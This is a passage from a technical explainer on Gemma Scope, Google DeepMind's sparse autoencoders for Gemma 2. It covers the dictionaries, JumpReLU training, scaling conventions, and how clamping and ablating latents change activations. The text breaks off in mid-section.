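# Gemma Scope: editing the internal features of Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders and transcoders

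## Gemma 2, sparse autoencoders and the 2024 release

Gemma Scope is a collection of small neural networks that let researchers read and edit the internal state of Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. Google DeepMind released it on 31 July 2024 together with the smallest Gemma 2 model (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*). Most of the collection consists of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE takes the long vector of numbers that a language model computes for a word and rewrites it as a sum of a few components, many of which seem to track something a person can name, such as idioms. A researcher can turn one component up or down while the model runs and compare the resulting text with what the model writes without the change. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its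 internal parts. *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025) provides similar tools for the newer Gemma 3 models.

### What a layer of Gemma 2 does

Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, 2B, 9B and 27B, named for their approximate number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in billions. The smallest has 2.61 billion, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025), so some Gemma Scope tables label it "2.6B". Google trained the 27B model from scratch and the two smaller ones to imitate a larger model's predictions, according to the family's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024). Each size comes as a base model, pretrained on web documents, code and scientific articles, and as a chat model, trained further to follow instructions.

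All of them are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same basic design. The 2B model has 26 layers, the 9B has 42 and the 27B has 46. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a starting vector for each one. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) gives the vector's length as 2,304 numbers in 2B and 3,584 in 9B. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

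Each layer adds to the stream twice. Attention first adds information from earlier tokens. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in", for example, the vector for the final "in" can then include information about the tower. Several attention heads do this in parallel (eight in 2B, sixteen in 9B), each with its own learned rule for which earlier tokens to draw on. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by learned weights to get the values of thousands of neurons, passes those values through a nonlinear function, and combines the results into a vector of the original length, which the layer adds to the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

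An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one point along this route. The edits in this field change activations but not parameters, so an edit lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it.

### Why single neurons make poor handles

Concepts mostly do not line up with individual neurons, although researchers in the early days of the field hoped they would, according to *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of the release. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. Silencing that neuron to stop a model writing about cities would probably damage its dates and code as well.

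In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation. Suppose a network represents a concept as a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that an activation can contain more or less of. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more concepts than it has dimensions, with some imprecision. The paper calls this superposition. The imprecision takes the form of interference, in which the presence of one concept makes others with overlapping directions look slightly present too. Interference stays low if concepts are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most text, because two overlapping concepts then seldom appear on the same token.

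Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a small network to compress five artificial features, of unequal importance, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, though it would explain the polysemantic neurons.

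Researchers have even less reason to look at single coordinates in the residual stream. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. The residual stream has no such step, so one could rotate its axes, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. A researcher who wants to edit a concept therefore has to find its direction first, and the space may hold many more concept directions than coordinates.

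### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE is an attempt to learn those directions from data. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for every entry in a long learned list, and nearly all of the strengths come out as zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that entry's fixed direction and adds everything up:

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_M d_M$$

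Here $d_i$ is the direction of entry $i$, a vector with the same number of dimensions as $x$; $f_i$ is the entry's strength on this token, which is never negative; and $b$ is a constant offset. *Gemma Scope*, the technical report on the release (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), calls each learned entry a latent, to distinguish it from any concept the language model itself may represent. Many other papers use "feature" for both. The full list of latents is the SAE's dictionary, and the number of latents, $M$, is its width. Gemma Scope's encoders use the JumpReLU function, which sets a latent's strength to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced this encoder design.

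One widely used SAE for layer 20 of the 2B model has 16,384 latents, about seven times the 2,304 numbers in the activation. On an average token, 71 latents are active. The SAE thus replaces 2,304 numbers that mean little individually with about 71 strengths that might each be interpretable.

An SAE is trained to rebuild the activation accurately while using few latents, without any concepts being specified in advance. Researchers then interpret a latent by collecting the passages on which it is strongest and looking for what they have in common. Google DeepMind's announcement shows a latent that is active on "hot" in "hot cakes", "socks" in "knock their socks off" and "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", which suggests that it has to do with idioms. Because there are thousands of latents, researchers commonly use a language model to label them from these passages. Hussein, Raval and colleagues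 (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, mapped 16,384 Gemma Scope latents in this way and found that a large number concerned programming and code, probably because the training data did.

A label of this kind is a guess about when a latent is active. An experiment is needed to answer the separate question of how turning the latent up changes the model's output. Lieberum and colleagues list "Do SAEs really find the 'true' concepts in a model?" among the open problems.

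### Four numbers that describe a dictionary

Each dictionary has a width and an L0, which is the average number of latents active on a token. A lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. For a given width and training method, sparser dictionaries generally rebuild activations less accurately, and wider ones do better at the same L0. Two other numbers measure this accuracy.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's error with the error of a trivial guess:

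$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over the whole dataset. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and at 1 the SAE does no better than someone who answers with the average every time.

Delta loss is how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. A language model's loss is higher when the model gives lower probability to the token that comes next, so a larger delta loss means the reconstruction makes the model's predictions worse. Lieberum and colleagues computed both measures on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each.

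FVU was roughly similar for SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, but delta loss was consistently higher on the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this is because earlier layers can reach later ones only through the residual stream, so an error there affects everything downstream, while the output of one attention or MLP step is typically a small fraction of the stream, so an error in it gets diluted. If that is right, deliberate edits to the residual stream should also have a larger effect on the model and carry a greater risk of breaking something.

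None of these numbers measures whether a latent is useful for editing. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field had no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, and a dictionary can have a low delta loss even if none of its latents steers the model usefully.

### What the release contains

Gemma Scope has SAEs at three sites in a layer, and the choice of site affects what an edit does. The attention output SAE takes the concatenated outputs of all the heads, before the layer's last attention matrix mixes them. In 2B this is a vector of 2,048 numbers, 256 from each of eight heads. Directions at this site are not directions in the residual stream, and an edit must pass through the matrix and a rescaling step to get there. The MLP output SAE takes the vector after rescaling, just before the layer adds it to the residual stream. The residual stream SAE is applied at the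 end of the layer, after the attention and MLP outputs have both been added.

The table summarizes Lieberum and colleagues' inventory. Layer numbers start at 0, and the widths are powers of two, from 16,384 (16K) to 1,048,576 (1M).

| Model | Site | Layers | Widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | attention output, MLP output, residual stream | all 26 | 16K, 65K |
| 2B base | residual stream | 12 | 32K, 131K, 262K, 524K |
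| 2B base | residual stream | 5, 12, 19 | 1M |
| 2B base | MLP input to MLP output (transcoders) | all 26 | 16K |
| 9B base | attention output, MLP output, residual stream | all 42 | 16K, 131K |
| 9B base | residual stream | 20 | 32K, 65K, 262K, 524K |
| 9B base | residual stream | 9, 20, 31 | 1M |
| 27B base | residual stream | 10, 22, 34 | 131K |
| 9B chat | residual stream | 9, 20, 31 | 16K, 131K |

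Lieberum and colleagues count "more than 400" SAEs in the main release. Most of these are the 408 SAEs that cover two widths at three sites in every layer of 2B and 9B. They trained several versions with different L0 for each combination of model, layer, site and width, and counting every version brings the total above 2,000. The main release has more than 30 million latents. Many of them probably overlap, as Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge, which is to be expected since neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream. They trained the 16K dictionaries on 4 billion tokens of text, the 1M dictionaries on 16 billion, and all others on 8 billion.

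Gemma Scope covers the other models much less fully than the 2B and 9B base models. The 27B model has SAEs for only three layers, all on the residual stream and at a single width. The 9B chat model also has SAEs for three layers, again only on the residual stream, and the 2B chat model has none of its own. The transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input and can therefore replace it, exist only for the 2B base model.

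The lack of chat dictionaries matters because people mostly want to edit models that answer questions. They can use the base model's SAEs instead, and Lieberum and colleagues tested how well that works. They had the 9B chat model write 1,024 responses, then spliced in reconstructions from SAEs trained on either the base model or the chat model. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but the gap in FVU was wider. They speculate that instruction training mostly re-weights concepts the base model already had and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. For 2B, they had no chat SAEs to compare with, so they relied on FVU alone and judged that the base SAEs transfer well. These results are decent evidence that base SAEs generally work on chat models, but a base dictionary could still lack the latents needed for a specific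 edit, such as changing how a chat model refuses a request.

### Why DeepMind published it

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are expensive to train, and Lieberum and colleagues argue that the expense had limited what researchers outside industry could attempt. Other ways of working with a model's internals take little compute. For example, researchers can compute a steering vector from a model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, then add it to the model's activations to push its output in one direction. Earlier SAE projects had mostly studied small models or a single layer of a larger one, and some of the most prominent used proprietary models that outsiders could not examine.

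Lieberum and colleagues estimate that Gemma Scope used more than 20 per cent of the compute needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Google DeepMind's announcement puts it at about 15 per cent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute used to generate the larger model's predictions that 9B learned from. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which the announcement equates to about a million copies of English Wikipedia. Activations from a single site in one layer of 9B take up about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens. The team stored the activations instead of regenerating them for each training run because they estimated that regenerating them even once would cost at least ten times as much as storing them.

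The SAE weights have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and adapt them with attribution. Google licenses the Gemma 2 models separately, under its own terms.

The technical report ends with a long list of open problems to work on with the release, several of which involve editing. These include comparing steering vectors with steering or clamping SAE latents (clamping means forcing a latent to a chosen value), and using SAEs to improve steering vectors, for example by removing irrelevant latents. The list also includes detecting or fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training, and extending to larger models a method for tracing how latents in different layers combine into a computation. Supporting this kind of tracing is a major reason the suite covers every layer and site.

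The steering problems appear under a heading about real-world tasks "compared to fair baselines". The baseline matters because if a steering vector that takes a few minutes to compute changes a model's output as well as a latent does, the SAE has added nothing for that purpose, however interpretable its latents look. An SAE might still be worth training, since it supplies thousands of candidate directions at once, including some for concepts nobody thought to write contrasting prompts for.

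### The tools around it

The weights are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* landing page there links to nine repositories, one for each combination of model and dictionary type.

Most newcomers will meet Gemma Scope on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that runs in a browser. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes it as a public database of what researchers have extracted from models and a set of free tools that need no GPU. Each latent has a page showing the texts that activate it most strongly, the output tokens it promotes most and how often it is active, with a box where visitors can test their own text. Neuronpedia's *Steering* documents the steering page, where a visitor picks a latent, sets its strength with a slider and types a message. The page then shows replies from the untouched and steered models side by side. The default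 method adds the latent's direction, multiplied by the chosen strength, to the activations. The 2B demo uses the layer-20 dictionary with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 71.

SAELens is a Python library that loads a Gemma Scope dictionary by name and attaches it to the running model. Its *Usage Guide* shows how to set a latent to zero and how to add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. SAELens is built on TransformerLens, which provides access to the model itself through hooks. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes these as named points throughout the network where a short function can read, change or replace an activation as it passes.

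Because each spot in the model has several dictionaries, SAELens also offers a default, the "canonical" one, whose L0 is closest to 100. According to the model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the repository of residual stream SAEs for the 2B base model, these defaults are probably "reasonably useful for most tasks". The card also includes a warning about small labelling errors and duplicate SAEs, so anyone repeating a published edit should check the layer, width and L0 as well as the latent's number.

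## How a latent's value is computed, and what training fixed in advance

An edit is usually specified by a dictionary, a latent's number and a value. Wu (2024), in *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope*, takes latent 10,004 from the layer-20 dictionary for 2B, the strongest latent on several tokens of a question about wormholes. Wu adds its direction to the 2B chat model's activations at a strength of 100. Asked whether poodles or doodles are cuter, the model then offers a "Space-travel, time-travel" doodle. Whether 100 is large depends on how the SAE computes its latents' strengths and on the units that training fixed for them.

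### From activation to latents and back

The encoder begins by computing a score for every latent, called its pre-activation:

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$$

In Wu's dictionary, $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds 16,384 patterns of 2,304 numbers, one pattern per latent. The score $z_i$ is the dot product of the activation $x$ with pattern $i$, plus a constant for that latent, so it is high when the activation resembles the pattern. JumpReLU then compares each score with that latent's own learned threshold $\theta_i$, which is always positive:

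$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The decoder turns the surviving strengths back into an activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

This is the previous section's weighted sum of directions in matrix form, with the directions $d_i$ as the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The computation is two matrix multiplications with a comparison in between, and it takes a few lines in Wu's notebook. Each latent's strength is computed independently of the others, so monitoring one latent requires only its pattern, constant and threshold.

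### JumpReLU against ReLU and TopK

Earlier SAEs used ReLU, which keeps every positive score and sets the rest to zero. TopK SAEs keep the K highest scores on each token. The table applies these rules to five invented scores on one token, with every JumpReLU threshold set to 4.

| Rule | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before any rule | −3 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 12 |
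| ReLU | 0 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 12 |
| ReLU, constants lowered by 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 8 |
| TopK, K = 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 12 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds at 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 | 12 |

Suppose latents 2 and 3 are false positives, with scores slightly above zero although their concepts are absent. Plain ReLU keeps both. Lowering the constants removes them but also subtracts 4 from every remaining strength. Google DeepMind (2024) describes this as a conflict between detecting which features are present and estimating their strength. The usual training penalty for ReLU SAEs, called L1, worsens the underestimation. It is proportional to the sum of the strengths, so training can reduce it by making every strength slightly too small, an effect known as shrinkage.

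JumpReLU's threshold determines which latents are active without changing the strengths of those latents. Evaluation figures on Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page, which covers a layer-12 dictionary, suggest that this avoids shrinkage. The reconstructions have an average length of 138, against 149 for the real activations. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.92, almost exactly the ratio of their lengths, so scaling the reconstructions up would bring them no closer to the originals. The missing length comes from parts of the activations that the dictionary doesn't represent.

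TopK also separates the two jobs, but it fixes the number of active latents at K. A full stop and a dense technical term therefore get the same number, and whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' scores. JumpReLU lets the number vary from token to token, but gives weaker control over sparsity during training. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training runs that added random noise to the scores while aiming for an L0 of 256. At the two noisiest settings, the JumpReLU SAEs reached only 122 and 203. Gemma Scope's training added no such noise, but it had no target L0 either. The team could only set the weight of the sparsity penalty and measure the resulting L0.

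Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs, each with 131,000 latents, on three layers of 9B. Gated SAEs are an earlier design that also separates detection from strength. At equal L0, JumpReLU's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less than those of Gated SAEs, and about as much as TopK's or slightly less. Five human raters judged latents from the three designs about equally interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents that are active on over 10 per cent of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 per cent of any dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU "a mild improvement", which seems fair. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the JumpReLU recipe, for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba.

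### The loss, and a threshold without a gradient

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the thresholds to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much each one adds to the loss. Unlike an L1 penalty, this penalty is the same for a latent at strength 5 as for one at strength 50, so it doesn't push active latents toward smaller values.

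The threshold is hard to train with gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, because gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how the loss changes when that parameter moves slightly. With the scores of 3.9 and 4.1 from the table, raising the threshold from 4 to 4.05 leaves the same latents active at the same strengths, so neither term of the loss changes and the gradient is zero. If the threshold rises past 4.1, the loss jumps. On any single token, the loss is flat between such jumps, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust the threshold.

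The average loss over many tokens is smooth, however. Among billions of tokens, some always have a score just above the threshold, and raising the threshold a little switches the latent off on that small share of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues work out the slope of this average:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \,\big|\, z_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\; p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

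Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often the latent's score falls right at its threshold. $I_i$ is the increase in squared error from switching the latent off there, counting it as half on at the threshold. Switching it off also lowers the loss by $\lambda$. If the increase in error is smaller than $\lambda$, the slope is negative and training raises the threshold. If the increase is larger, training lowers the threshold. The threshold stops moving once a barely active latent reduces the squared error by $\lambda$ on average.

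To estimate that slope from a batch of tokens, the team used a straight-through estimator. The SAE runs forward with the true, abrupt JumpReLU. When the training program then works backwards to compute gradients, it uses a substitute for the missing derivative, which *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) writes out case by case:

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial \theta_i} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{cases} -\theta_i/\varepsilon & \text{if } z_i \text{ is within } \varepsilon/2 \text{ of } \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

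For the count of active latents, training uses a similar substitute, $-1/\varepsilon$ inside the same window. Only tokens whose scores fall inside the window affect the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that averaging these substitutes over a batch gives a standard statistical estimate of the true slope above.

Lieberum and colleagues set the window's width $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 throughout, after rescaling the activations to a typical length of 1. They write that a wide window gives steady but biased estimates, which lead to good sparsity but worse reconstruction. A very narrow window makes the estimates so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the SAE never becomes sparse.

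The sparsity penalty directly changes only the thresholds. The encoder's patterns and the decoder's directions receive gradients only from the reconstruction error, so the penalty affects them indirectly, by changing which latents are active.

### Values that never occur in training

After training, a latent's value is either zero or above its threshold. The decoder never received a negative value or a positive value below the threshold.

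Ablating a latent sets it to zero, a value the decoder was routinely trained on. An average token activates 71 of the 16,384 latents, so a typical latent is at zero on more than 99 per cent of tokens. Clamping a latent to a small positive number may instead put it in the gap between zero and its threshold, outside the values common in training. The released files include the thresholds, so anyone planning such an edit can check for this. Negative clamps, which some unlearning experiments use, always fall outside the range that training covered.

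Negative values are still legitimate. The decoder is linear, so a strength of −20 subtracts 20 units of the direction $d_i$. The language model was never trained together with the SAE, and its ordinary activations may well point partly against $d_i$. But the SAE's training provides no evidence about how the model responds to the edited activations.

The gap also limits ablation. A faintly present concept may give a score of 3.9 against a threshold of 4, and the latent's value is then zero. The activation's component along that direction ends up in the error term unless other latents account for it. If the edit adds the error term back, as is usual, that component remains in the activation.

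### Unit directions and raw units

Lieberum and colleagues rescaled every decoder direction to length 1 after each training update, so changing any one latent by 50 moves the activation by a distance of 50. (Changing two latents by 50 each moves it by about 71 if their directions are at right angles, and by up to 100 if they nearly coincide.) The rescaling makes edits within one dictionary much easier to compare, because a strength of 50 could otherwise be a far bigger edit on a long direction than on a short one. JumpReLU did not strictly require the rescaling, since an L0 penalty does not depend on how the SAE divides size between strengths and directions.

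The encoder's patterns have no such constraint. They start as copies of the decoder's directions but train separately. Neuronpedia's histogram for the layer-12 dictionary shows cosine similarities between the two from roughly 0.3 to 0.9, so the pattern that activates a latent is not quite the direction the latent writes. If someone adds 50 units of $d_i$ to an activation and runs the encoder again, latent $i$'s score will generally not rise by exactly 50, and other latents' scores will also change.

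Comparing strengths *across* dictionaries is harder, because of a step the team took after training. The length of raw activations varies by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. To use the same training settings everywhere, Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations at a given site by a constant $C$, chosen so that their mean squared length became 1. Users would have found it a nuisance to repeat that division, so the team built $C$ into the released parameters:

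$$\theta' = C\,\theta, \qquad b'_{\text{dec}} = C\,b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b'_{\text{enc}} = C\,b_{\text{enc}} - C\,W_{\text{enc}}\,b_{\text{dec}}$$

The last formula also incorporates a step from training, in which the SAE subtracted the decoder's offset from the activation before encoding it. The two weight matrices are unchanged. The released SAE accepts raw activations, and every strength is $C$ times larger than during training.

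The same number can then mean different things. Suppose two dictionaries have $C = 50$ and $C = 200$ (invented values), and a latent in each had the same threshold and strength during training.

| | C = 50 | C = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.02 in training | 1 | 4 |
| Strength of 0.1 in training | 5 | 20 |
| A change of 50, relative to a typical activation's length | 100% | 25% |
| Clamping the latent to 3 | above the threshold | in the gap below it |

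In one dictionary, a change of 50 is as long as a whole activation vector, and clamping a latent to 3 gives it an ordinary, fairly weak value. In the other, a change of 50 is moderate, and clamping to 3 gives the latent a value that never occurred in training.

In the layer-12 dictionary for 2B, Neuronpedia reports about 80 active latents per token with strengths that sum to 532, so an active latent averages about 6.6. A strength of 100 there would be about fifteen times that average and two-thirds of a typical activation's length. For layer 9 of the larger model, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 9-gemmascope-res-16k* page gives an activation length of 124, and its other figures imply an average active strength of about 5.1. These two dictionaries are close, but judging whether 100 is large or small in Wu's layer-20 dictionary requires that dictionary's own figures. A paper that reports only the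 strength it set doesn't give readers enough information to judge the size of the edit.

### The token that training left out

Gemma's tokenizer puts a beginning-of-sequence marker in front of every text. Lieberum and colleagues excluded this marker's activations from the training data, along with those of end-of-sequence and padding tokens. They also excluded these tokens when measuring reconstruction quality, so the published scores don't measure how the SAEs behave on them.

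The sparse autoencoder handles the beginning-of-sequence marker badly. Wu's notebook, which reproduces a result from the official Gemma Scope tutorial, counts the latents with a strength above 1 on each token of the wormhole question. The thirteen ordinary tokens each have between 47 and 93, while the beginning-of-sequence marker has 7,017, or 43 per cent of the dictionary.

The SAEs never trained on the beginning-of-sequence token, so an edit that replaces its activation with the SAE's reconstruction puts something close to noise at the start of the text, where every later token can attend to it. Code that clamps latents should skip this position. Averages should leave it out too, because this one token can contribute more active latents than a whole paragraph. Automatic labels can also mislead. Neuronpedia labels a latent in layer 1 of 9B as marking the beginning-of-sequence token, but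 the SAE cannot have learned the latent for that purpose.

When training the few dictionaries for the 9B chat model, the team also left out the fixed tokens that open a user's turn. These tokens' activations have much larger norms than the rest and are identical in every document.

### Running at lower precision

Lieberum and colleagues trained every SAE with 32-bit numbers. People commonly run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that halves the memory but keeps only two or three significant digits. A small rounding error can push a score across JumpReLU's threshold, so the team measured delta loss at different levels of L0 and found a negligible difference between running both the SAE and the language model in 32-bit and running both in bfloat16.

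The memory saved by using 16-bit weights matters most when loading SAEs for many layers at once, for example to trace a computation through the model. An SAE with 16,384 latents for the 2B residual stream has about 75 million weights. A set covering all 26 layers takes nearly 8 gigabytes at 32 bits and nearly 4 at 16, compared with about 5 for the model at 16 bits. The published check covers reconstruction, though, so an edit that depends on a latent close to its threshold is worth rerunning at full precision.

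### What the objective never measured

The squared error in the training loss depends only on the length of the error, not its direction, although some directions in an activation strongly influence the next token and others hardly affect it. A dictionary may therefore devote latents to large, frequent patterns that matter little to the output, and represent a small but influential direction poorly.

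Training also never involved editing a latent, running the rest of Gemma 2 and adjusting the SAE based on the output. Computing delta loss does involve running the rest of the model, but on the unedited reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list model control among the uses that still needed testing.

For Gemma Scope 2, which also changed the sparsity penalty, Google DeepMind finetuned a few dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. That should favour latents with some influence on the output. But the finetuning optimizes how the model behaves when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, and it never turns a latent up or down either.

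## What clamping, ablating and adding do to an activation

The SAE's formulas let us calculate exactly how an edit changes the activation, even though no edits were tested during training. Researchers use half a dozen editing operations under different names, but most move the activation along one latent's decoder direction and differ only in how far they move it.

### The operations

A hook replaces the activation $x$ for one token at one site with an edited version $x'$, and the model continues from $x'$. Let $f_i$ be the strength of latent $i$ on this token and $d_i$ its decoder direction. The table gives the strength that each operation substitutes for $f_i$, and the resulting change in the activation, $x' - x$, if the code also adds back the error term.

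| Operation | New strength | Change in the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $0$ | $-f_i\,d_i$ |
| Mean-ablation | a fixed reference $r$ | $(r - f_i)\,d_i$ |
| Clamping | a chosen value $a$ | $(a - f_i)\,d_i$ |
| Scaling | $k f_i$ | $(k-1)\,f_i\,d_i$ |
| Adding | $f_i + s$ | $s\,d_i$ |
| Conditional clamping | $a$ if $f_i > 0$, otherwise $0$ | $(a - f_i)\,d_i$ if $f_i > 0$, otherwise none |

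*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses both kinds of ablation. Mean-ablation replaces the latent's strength with a reference value, such as its average, so it removes only what is particular to this text. The scaling formula comes from *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which applies it to models that control robots. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do SAE research, uses plain addition.

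Ablating or scaling a latent has no effect on tokens where it is inactive, which for a typical latent is nearly every token, so neither can introduce a concept that the text lacks. Clamping to a positive value or adding can introduce one, because both change every token they are applied to. Clamping also erases the latent's pattern across tokens, so a latent that was strong on one word and inactive on the next has the same value on both.

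Conditional clamping matters mostly when the clamp value is negative. Suppose a latent is active on five tokens in a 1,000-token passage, each time at 12. An ordinary clamp to −20 changes the latent's activation by −32 on those five tokens and by −20 on the other 995, so it alters text unrelated to the concept. A conditional clamp changes only the five. But it relies on the encoder to detect the concept, and its effect jumps at the latent's threshold. If the threshold is 8, the clamp doesn't change a token with a score of 7.9, but it lowers the activation by 28.1 on a token with a score of 8.1.

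### Why the rest of the activation stays put

The SAE splits an activation into its reconstruction and an error term $\epsilon$, the part it fails to rebuild:

$$x = b + \sum_j f_j\,d_j + \epsilon$$

To clamp latent $i$ to $a$, the code replaces $f_i$ with $a$ in the sum and leaves everything else alone:

$$x' = b + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,d_j + a\,d_i + \epsilon$$

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the offset, all the other latents and the error term:

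$$x' - x = (a - f_i)\,d_i$$

The result is exact no matter how poorly the SAE reconstructs the activation. It holds for any activation function, including JumpReLU, because it depends only on the decoder being linear.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) derives the same cancellation for adding and uses it to save computation. A literal implementation encodes the activation once and decodes it twice, but the paper's method only adds a multiple of one direction. Adding a fixed amount therefore needs no encoder while the model runs, whereas clamping still needs one to compute the latent's current strength.

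In this form, steering with an SAE latent is the same kind of operation as steering with a vector computed from contrasting prompts, and differs only in where the direction comes from. The SAE's reconstruction quality therefore does not affect how the edit changes the activation, although it may give some indication of how well the SAE learned its directions.

### What happens without the error term

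Some implementations pass on the edited reconstruction alone. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes clamping this way: the SAE decodes the edited strengths and sends the result to the next component. The change is then

$$x' - x = (a - f_i)\,d_i - \epsilon$$

so the edit also deletes everything the SAE failed to represent, on every token it touches. That can easily be the larger part of the change. In the layer-12 dictionary described earlier, the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions is 0.92. For an activation of length 150, this implies an error term about 59 long. Ablating a latent with a strength of 12 moves the activation by 12, so dropping the error term would move it about five times as far as the intended edit.

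A fair test of such an edit compares it with the unedited reconstruction, because comparing it with the original model mixes the latent's effect with the SAE's errors. The robot-control experiments included a reconstruction-only condition for this kind of check, and their steering edits kept the error term.

Dropping the error term can still make sense when the aim is to remove a concept, because it removes any trace of the concept left in that term. However, it also removes a good deal of unrelated information.

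### A worked example

Suppose a latent has a threshold of 8 and a strength of 12 on some token, and the activation has length 150. These numbers are invented, though the length is close to the average of 149 in the layer-12 dictionary. Suppose also that the activation's component along $d_i$ is exactly 12. In practice it could be larger or smaller, because other latents and the error term can overlap with the same direction. With the error term kept, three clamps give:

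| Clamp to | Change along $d_i$ | Size relative to the activation | New length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 8% | 149.5 |
| −20 | −32 | 21% | 150.9 |
| 100 | +88 | 59% | 179.9 |

The new length follows from the Pythagorean theorem. The part of the activation perpendicular to $d_i$ has length $\sqrt{150^2 - 12^2} \approx 149.5$ and doesn't change. After the largest clamp, the component along $d_i$ is 100, so the activation's new length is $\sqrt{149.5^2 + 100^2} \approx 179.9$.

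Ablation is a small edit here. The clamp to −20 barely changes the activation's length, though it reverses the activation's component along the latent's direction. The clamp to 100 is a large edit. If the latent's score had been just under the threshold, its strength would have been zero, and the clamps to −20 and 100 would have moved the activation by −20 and +100 along that direction.

### One direction, several latents

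The activation moves along a single direction, but other latents' encoders may respond to movement along it. If latent $j$ has encoder pattern $e_j$, the edit shifts its score by

$$\Delta z_j = (a - f_i)\; e_j \cdot d_i$$

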